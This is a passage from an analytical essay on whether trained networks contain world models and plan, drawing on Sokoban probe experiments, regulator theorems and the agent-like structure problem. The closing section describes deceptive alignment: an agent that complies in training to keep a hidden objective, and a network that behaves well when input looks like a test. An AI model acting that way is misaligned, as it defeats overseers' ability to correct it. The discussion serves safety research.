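| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The random results varied widely between probes, so the control is rough. Even so, the edits in layer 3 are strong evidence that the network acts on its plan. The decoded plan also appeared at about the point in training when extra time began to help. Evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, since it comes mainly from watching them change in selected levels.

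### Features that a probe finds but the network barely uses

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested similar probes on hard levels from the standard collection. They trained their own DRC(3,3) network, with 1.29 million parameters. In the table, a perfect probe scores 100 for prediction. The next column shows the share of edits that changed the agent's action as intended, and the last shows the share of cases in which at least one possible alternative worked without an obvious dead end.

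| Feature | Prediction score | Edits that worked | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box's next push | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's next move from each square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

A probe can therefore usually predict which box comes next, but changing its answer rarely changes the agent's choice. Someone who saw only the prediction scores might think the network relied on this feature nearly as much as on the box directions.

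Bush and colleagues had much more success than Taufeeque and colleagues when editing the agent's own route. Their levels had two open routes, and they edited several squares at once and repeated the edits at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only one square on a difficult board, so the rest of the plan may have contradicted the edit. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use the information being edited.

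The network also learned to take extra time to plan, without explicit instruction. The agent sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. During these circles its decoded plan improved by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 at matched times in other episodes. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave it six waiting steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared.

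They nevertheless concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in the sense of generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They failed to find a value for each plan, and the benefit of extra time didn't track the amount of work a standard search algorithm needed for the same level.

### Reading the plan from individual channels

In their next paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly revised that conclusion when they found they could read the plan without a probe. DRC(3,3)'s memory has 96 channels, each with one number for every square of the board. In some channels, a high number means that a box on that square will go right. Other channels represent other directions, the agent's own moves or more distant parts of the plan.

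They identified 59 of these path channels by inspection. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. To check that the difference didn't come just from the number of channels, they also did this to a random 37 of the path channels, which reduced the share solved by 41.3%.

Direct edits to the channels also worked better than edits through probes. The success rate rose from 20.7% to 53.2% for the agent's own movements and from 82.5% to 86.3% for boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues think the earlier probes gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

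The researchers could also see how the network builds its plan. Its connections extend a route one square at a time in the direction that the channel represents, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Through other connections, the strongest route at each square suppresses the rest. In a level with two equally short routes, both were present at first, but one soon disappeared. When they removed the connections between the competing directions, both routes remained.

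This is much closer to search than their earlier result suggested, but the network seems to take whichever route it can complete first, rather than comparing lengths. This usually favours short routes, since they take fewer ticks to build. In one test, a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7. When Taufeeque and colleagues wrote all but two squares of each route into the network's memory, it took the longer route. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it took the shorter.

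Four more networks trained from different random starts had similar channels and connections. But all five played Sokoban with the same architecture, which suits the game unusually well. Its memory has one place for each square of the board, and its connections link each place to its neighbours. The networks had to learn which directions a push can take and what blocks it, but the designers supplied the layout of the board. The researchers also can't yet explain what makes the network switch from one box to another when it does.

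### Accurate predictions without the expected model

Evidence from sequence models gives less support to the idea that good performance requires a coherent world model. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and several co-authors trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by their predictions included many streets that don't exist. The networks' routes often failed when the researchers forced detours. Networks trained on random routes did better than those trained on the shortest ones, presumably because random routes include more varied combinations of streets.

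Vafa and colleagues (2025) proposed a more general test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They give a trained network a small amount of data from a new task and see how it extrapolates. If the network has learned a particular model of the domain, it should extrapolate in the way that model implies.

Vafa and colleagues applied the test to a network that predicted the paths of planets very accurately. The new task was to predict the forces on the planets. Newton's law makes the force between two bodies proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formula they found to fit the network's force predictions was nonsensical.

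Lack of data doesn't seem to explain the failure. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that it persisted in a transformer the size of GPT-2 trained on up to 20 billion tokens of planetary motion. The paper's subtitle indicates that it looks for an explanation in inductive biases, the assumptions that a network's design and training favour. On this view, the failure may come from a particular way of training transformers rather than from a general limit on prediction.

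Part of the disagreement is about the word "model". A network that forecasts the planets' next positions meets most of the narrow definition of a world model because it predicts the next state, though this task has no actions whose effects it could predict. Vafa and colleagues also require a compact law that gives the right answers to new questions. Planets move in ellipses, so a network can predict their positions by continuing the curve, without representing a force.

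The thermostat with one goal had the same problem. Several sets of transition probabilities were consistent with its value for a cold room, and a second goal was needed to choose between them. Many internal rules are compatible with accurate predictions of orbits, and predicting more orbits of the same kind may not favour Newton's.

### Recurrence, variety and tests of use

Recurrence seems to matter more for improving a plan over time than for having one. It clearly helps DRC(3,3), which can apply the same connections repeatedly and keep a half-finished route in memory between moves. But a recurrent network with an ordinary flat memory solved only 74% of the Sokoban levels in Guez and colleagues' comparison, and they found no benefit from extra time in a simpler network of that kind. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, which has no recurrence, and Taufeeque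 and colleagues report in their 2024 paper that a ResNet has a plan that affects its actions.

Variety better explains how much information a network contains. In the windy version of FourRooms, a single goal left the transition probabilities undetermined, while four goals nearly determined them. Variety of states alone wouldn't have been enough, since the single-goal agent could visit the same cells as the other agents. Sokoban always has the same kind of goal, but every level arranges the walls, boxes and targets differently, so a memorised list of moves is of little use. The orbit predictor had a much narrower task than these agents.

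A network's size also affected how much it depended on the particular levels it was trained on. When Guez and colleagues limited training to 10,000 Sokoban levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on the training levels. A smaller version with one layer and one tick did 33.5 points worse. Similarly, the larger Reacher networks contained more accurate models.

Neither variety nor size shows whether a network uses what it contains. For Reacher, nobody has altered an agent's implied model and observed a change in its choices. How to do this isn't obvious, because the model is spread over the values of many states and goals. The Sokoban edits do show that the network uses what was edited, but most of them change the plan itself, and a plan could in principle come from stored habits without any prediction of what a push would do.

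One experiment in the 2025 Sokoban paper comes closer to testing part of a transition model. When a planned route runs into a wall, negative activity normally spreads back along the route from the wall and weakens it, so that another route can take over. Taufeeque and colleagues made this activity positive in a level where the network had to back out of a dead end, and the network then planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated the test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which a planned step had suddenly weakened next to negative activity. Reversing the sign of the activity prevented the weakening 85% of the time in the channels for distant moves and 49% of the time in those for immediate moves. The network therefore uses information about where a box can't go to select which route to keep.

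## What a stored model must contain before it can support planning

The Sokoban network's handling of blocked routes is a small piece of planning. A stored model can support planning only under four conditions:

1. Its predictions depend on the action. An oscillator that runs in step with the daily weather predicts the same disturbance whatever the heater does, so it can't favour one heater setting over another.
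2. It covers states and actions that the controller normally avoids. A plan is a chain of one-step predictions, each starting where the last one ended. To consider letting a room cool to 12 °C, a planner has to know how the room behaves at 12 °C, even if a good thermostat has never let it get that cold.
3. The agent's own computation can read it. Researchers could work out where each action led from the Reacher agents' values, but the agents themselves never did.
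4. Some process compares the options. It needs a goal by which to rank the predicted results, but it needn't try every possibility. Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, counts as search any process that takes in problems from a fairly broad range and returns plans that solve them.

### The theorems side by side

In this table, a controller uses a model if the theorem shows that its actions depend on what is modelled.

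| Theorem | What is modelled | Depends on the action? | Where the model lies | Shown to be used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | The system's events, possibly all treated alike | No | In the responses | The responses are the model |
| Wentworth and Harwood, partial evidence | The posterior over the system's state | No | In the controller's behaviour | No |
| Wentworth, two stages | The same posterior | No | In the controller's memory | Yes |
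| Francis and Wonham | The exosystem | No | In the controller | Yes, to cancel the disturbance |
| Wonham's abstract theorem | The exosystem, as far as the controller's states reveal it | No | In the controller's states | No |
| Baltieri and colleagues | The whole closed loop | No | In a map drawn by an observer | No |
| Sontag | The inputs the system adapts to | No | In the whole system, after a change of coordinates | Not as a separate part |
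| Virgo and colleagues | A set of possible environment states | Only for actions the agent takes | Attributed by an observer | No |
| Touchette and Lloyd | The system's present state | No | In the link between measurement and action | Yes, for any gain beyond open-loop control |
| Ruffini | The world's program | Unspecified | In information the two programs share | No |
| Harwood and colleagues | A little about the transition probabilities | Only which action is best | In an optimal policy | No |
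| Richens and Everitt | The causes of a payoff | On outside changes to the environment | In the policy | No |
| Richens and colleagues, Cifuentes, Lu and colleagues | The transition probabilities | Yes | In the policy, for an outside procedure to extract | No |
| Letcher and colleagues | The transition probabilities | Yes | In the learned values | No |
| Yamin and colleagues | Which environment the agent is in | No | In the agent's memory | Yes |
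| Nayebi | Observations after given actions | Yes | In the policy and memory | To place bets |

Most of the theorems that show a model is in use concern a state or a disturbance. A planner needs the present state to start its predictions, but it can't tell from that state alone where an action leads.

The theorems about transition probabilities have the opposite gap, since they establish what the effects of actions are but not that the agent consults this information. Nayebi comes closest to closing this gap, because the agent has to bet on what it would observe after a given sequence of actions. However, an agent can bet well on one sequence without being able to find the best one.

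### Heating a room while electricity is cheap

Suppose electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour from three to six in the morning and 40 cents from six to nine. It is 5 °C outside, the room is at 20 °C at three o'clock, and the owner will accept anything between 18 °C and 25 °C. The heater can deliver 3,000 watts. The hourly equation used earlier for the room gives these forecasts:

| Schedule | Temperature at six | Temperature at nine | Cost |
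|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 20 °C throughout | 20.0 °C | 20.0 °C | $2.25 |
| Hold 20 °C until six, then switch off | 20.0 °C | 15.9 °C | $0.45 |
| Full power until six, then switch off | 24.1 °C | 18.9 °C | $0.90 |

A planner would choose full power until six. It is the cheapest of the three schedules that keeps the room warm enough.

No calculation from the stored total of a thermostat with an integrator could give the same forecast correctly for every room. When the thermostat is holding the room at 20 °C, its stored total corresponds to 1,500 watts of heating, the amount the room needs at that moment. A second room loses heat at the same rate per degree but has much lighter walls, so warming it by one degree takes only a quarter as much heat. Holding that room at 20 °C also takes 1,500 watts, so the stored total is the same. But full power until six would heat the second room to 31.8 °C,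 and by nine it would have cooled to 10.8 °C, so the two rooms need different forecasts.

The thermostat could still carry out the plan. If the owner set it to 24 °C at three and 18 °C at six, it would heat the room early and then let it cool. But the owner would have done the planning, and would have needed to know roughly how quickly the room cools.

A goal-conditioned agent is a harder case. Suppose a heating agent has learned to reach many goals in a room with 30 possible temperatures and two heater settings. The owner asks it to keep the room between 18 °C and 25 °C for six hourly steps, with the heater off for the last three. If the agent is competent at goals of this depth, it will heat the room early. This correct behaviour wouldn't show whether the agent had compared schedules or had learned that goals of this kind require early heating.

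If the agent is also competent at the either-or bets in Richens and colleagues' proof, its policy determines the forecasts in the table. To extract them, an outside procedure has to find the agent's switching point for each of the 1,800 transition probabilities. With 50 attempts per bet and an optimal agent, it can find each point in about six queries by halving the range of possible values each time, which makes some 10,800 queries in total. The procedure then has to chain the probabilities together to predict the temperature at nine o'clock. The agent may be unable to do this itself. It would need a part that could put hypothetical goals to its own policy, record the answers and combine them.

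### Search in the territory and search in a map

The owner could also solve the heating problem without forecasts, by trying a different schedule each morning, reading the thermometer and the electricity meter, and keeping the cheapest schedule that worked. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (Wentworth, 2021) calls this search in the territory and contrasts it with search in a map, which uses a model.

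In Wentworth's example, someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that doesn't exceed a reference weight. They can compare the rocks on a balance, throwing away any that are too heavy and keeping the best so far. Or they can weigh every rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and make the same comparisons there. Both methods can use the same algorithm, but the first applies it to the rocks themselves and the second to records of them.

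A map takes effort to make, but one can make it before knowing the task and use it for many tasks. For example, a spreadsheet of rock weights can be used to find the lightest rock or a set of rocks with a given total weight. Wentworth connects this with his two-stage version of the good regulator theorem, where the evidence also arrives before the task. Searching in the territory requires fewer assumptions. A balance can compare rocks even if nobody knows their weights, and many feedback controllers work with a wrong model of the plant.

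Wentworth puts the thermostat in the territory group. It acts on the room until the error is gone, without ever comparing alternatives. By this standard, a controller can reliably control its environment without a map, but it cannot reuse what it knows for a new task. On one of the three trial mornings, the room would fall to 15.9 °C, and a change in prices would mean starting again.

A commenter objected that a map is useful only if its maker correctly guessed what to record. For example, a spreadsheet of rocks' weights doesn't help anyone find the most beautiful rock. The integrator's total has the same limitation.

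### The agent-like structure problem

It is an open question whether a system that behaves well must contain a map and a search process. Researchers call this the agent-like structure problem. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) credits Scott Garrabrant with the short form, which is whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Wentworth's 2022 post discusses a more specific conjecture, for which Thomas Kwa had offered a $5,000 prize. The conjecture is that a system which robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very probably contains a world model and a search process.

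Wentworth wants the search process and the world model to be identifiable parts of the system. The search process should interact with the rest of the system only by receiving problems and returning plans, and the world model should take in observations and answer queries from the search process. He calls the form of those queries "a wide-open question". He would give no credit for a proof that the system merely behaves as if it had these parts, and he cites the good regulator theorem as an example. The theorem of Richens and colleagues would presumably fail too, because its assumptions and conclusion are both about the policy.

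One commenter doubted that modelling and planning need to be separate. Suppose an agent repeatedly samples several world models, scores each by how well it fits the evidence, and adjusts its plan slightly towards what would work better under each model, giving more weight to the better-scoring models. The plan should converge on the one that an agent would reach by first finding the best model and then planning with it, even though this agent never stores a best model. The commenter conceded that this would generally take more computation, and thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient agents must keep modelling and planning separate.

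Another comment proposed a computer that waits 24 hours and then uses an undisclosed software flaw to take over machines across the internet. This computer affects distant things without a model or a plan. Someone replied that it isn't robust, because its attack stops working once the flaw is patched, while an agent that could plan would look for another flaw.

### Ruling out a lookup table

The standard counterexample to the conjecture is a lookup table, which pairs each possible input with an output. A large enough table could reproduce any planner's behaviour over a finite set of situations without comparing plans.

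Program size limits this argument, because a program shorter than the shortest possible table can't be a pure lookup table. Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, calculates that minimum length for a given set of correct answers, assuming the best possible compression of the table's entries. For a heating controller with two outputs, used equally often, and a program a million bits long, correct answers in 54,000 different situations are enough to rule out a pure table. Commenters pointed out that most real programs mix tables with calculation, and Harwood agreed that the bound excludes only pure lookup tables.

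*Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* bases its argument on how fast a policy's total success grows, instead of on size, in a series of ever larger environments. Each policy is run by a machine with finitely many internal states. A finite table eventually runs out of entries and falls back on a default action. If a policy's total success grows faster than that of every policy that always takes the same action, the policy can't be a table, and its machine must contain at least two separate loops that lead to different actions. The post acknowledges that this is a long way from an agent. Even an on/off thermostat has two such loops, one for staying on and one for staying off.

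Neither result shows that a controller must be a planner if it is not a lookup table, because it could instead be a feedback rule. The rule "heat when the room is too cold" takes only a few bits to write down and gives the right answer in any number of situations.

### Material for planning, or planning?

These results leave room for two opposed readings of capable neural networks.

On one reading, the theorems about many goals show that such networks hold the information needed for planning, so a network can be both a collection of heuristics and a planner. Richens and colleagues note that people often generalise by fast heuristics instead of deliberate planning, but argue that an agent's ability to generalise is still limited by how well it has learned the way the world works. They add that an accurate world model is enough, in principle, to work out a good policy for any well-defined objective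 without further experience. A network might therefore act by habit almost all the time and still contain what it would need to plan when habit failed. Newer theorems rely on weaker assumptions. Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* extends the result to agents that can't see the whole state, provided that the environment can be reset and probed repeatedly. The Sokoban networks provide direct evidence that a network trained without a model can form plans and act on them.

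The other side replies that a policy can contain information without performing search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its algorithm, not its results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the person who designed it did the optimizing. Similarly, a network that learns a separate output for every input is not an optimizer by this definition, however well it performs.

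Hubinger and colleagues also offer a simple calculation of when training would produce search. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Suppose training supplies P bits, the environment has N kinds of situation that each need a different policy, and it costs f(x) bits of training to build a network that can do x bits of search for itself. Each situation then receives

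(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 bits and each bit of search ability takes 50 bits of training. With 10 kinds of situation, a network trained only on heuristics gets 100 bits per situation, while one trained only to search gets 20. With 100 kinds, the heuristics get 10 bits per situation and search still gets 20. More varied situations therefore favour search, much as more varied goals made the theorems' models more complete. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. They also suggest that penalising a network for slow computation would favour heuristics, and that letting it store intermediate results would favour search.

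*LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits* (2026) applies the sceptical reading to language models. It proposes that they consist of very many short computations, which can take each other's outputs as inputs. According to the post, this would explain why the models of early 2026 were so capable without seeming to pursue goals relentlessly. As evidence, it describes models that try one approach after another and seldom use the details of a failure to build a better strategy.

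Written reasoning is the acknowledged weak point in the post's argument. A model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back can perform a much longer computation than a single pass through the network allows. One commenter noted that enough short circuits, suitably combined, can implement any program, including a search algorithm. A network can also describe an action in writing, predict its result and compare that with the result of another action, which would supply both the readable form and the comparison that the theorems leave out. A description of the parts is therefore not enough to determine whether the whole system plans.

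### What each side needs for a conclusion about deception

Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with an agent on a small grid. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. There are five rounds, and training can change the agent only after round one and round two. If the agent goes to B in the first round, training replaces its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, it keeps its objective and can reach B in the remaining three.

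Working this out requires everything on the list. The agent has to predict that going to B, but not A, will change it. Its model has to cover a modification it has never undergone and a period after training that it has never seen. It then has to read those predictions and compare one visit with three. Trial and error in the real environment wouldn't help, because an agent that went to B to see what happened would lose the objective that made the trial worthwhile.

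Hubinger and colleagues give three necessary conditions for deceptive alignment. The system's objective must extend beyond the next update to its parameters. The system must be able to model that training is selecting it for some objective, and have some idea what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end.

Those who think the theorems make deception more likely would have to establish these conditions separately. Richens and colleagues' theorem concerns a fixed policy in an environment where the agent can get from any state to any other. A permanent change to the agent's objective breaks both assumptions, and the agent can't return to training once it ends. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent competent at its training tasks has a model of training itself. A network could acquire such a model in other ways. For example, Hubinger and colleagues imagine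 a system that forecasts technology shares and infers its own situation from news about AI.

A network that had information that it was in training might still behave well for some other reason. The most telling experiment would change only what the network predicts will happen to it if it misbehaves, keeping its information about whether it is in training the same. If its good behaviour then disappeared, that would be strong evidence that it depended on the prediction. Researchers would still have to show that the network was protecting an objective of its own.

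Those who think that heuristics make deception unlikely have just as much to add to their argument. Lookup tables and thermostats show that a system can perform well without search, but not that training produces capable networks that work this way. Failing to find a separate world model wouldn't rule out search either, since the agent that mixes modelling with planning has no separate model to find. They would need evidence that no search happens across many steps of written reasoning, and some reason to expect this to hold as tasks become longer and more varied.

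A network that does no search could still behave badly after training. *Behavior versus structure* locates the danger in agent structure because such structure carries agent-like behaviour over to new situations, while good or bad behaviour on a limited set of inputs may not carry over. But a network could learn a simple rule such as "be careful when the input looks like a test". It would then behave well in training and might behave badly afterwards, without planning in either case.
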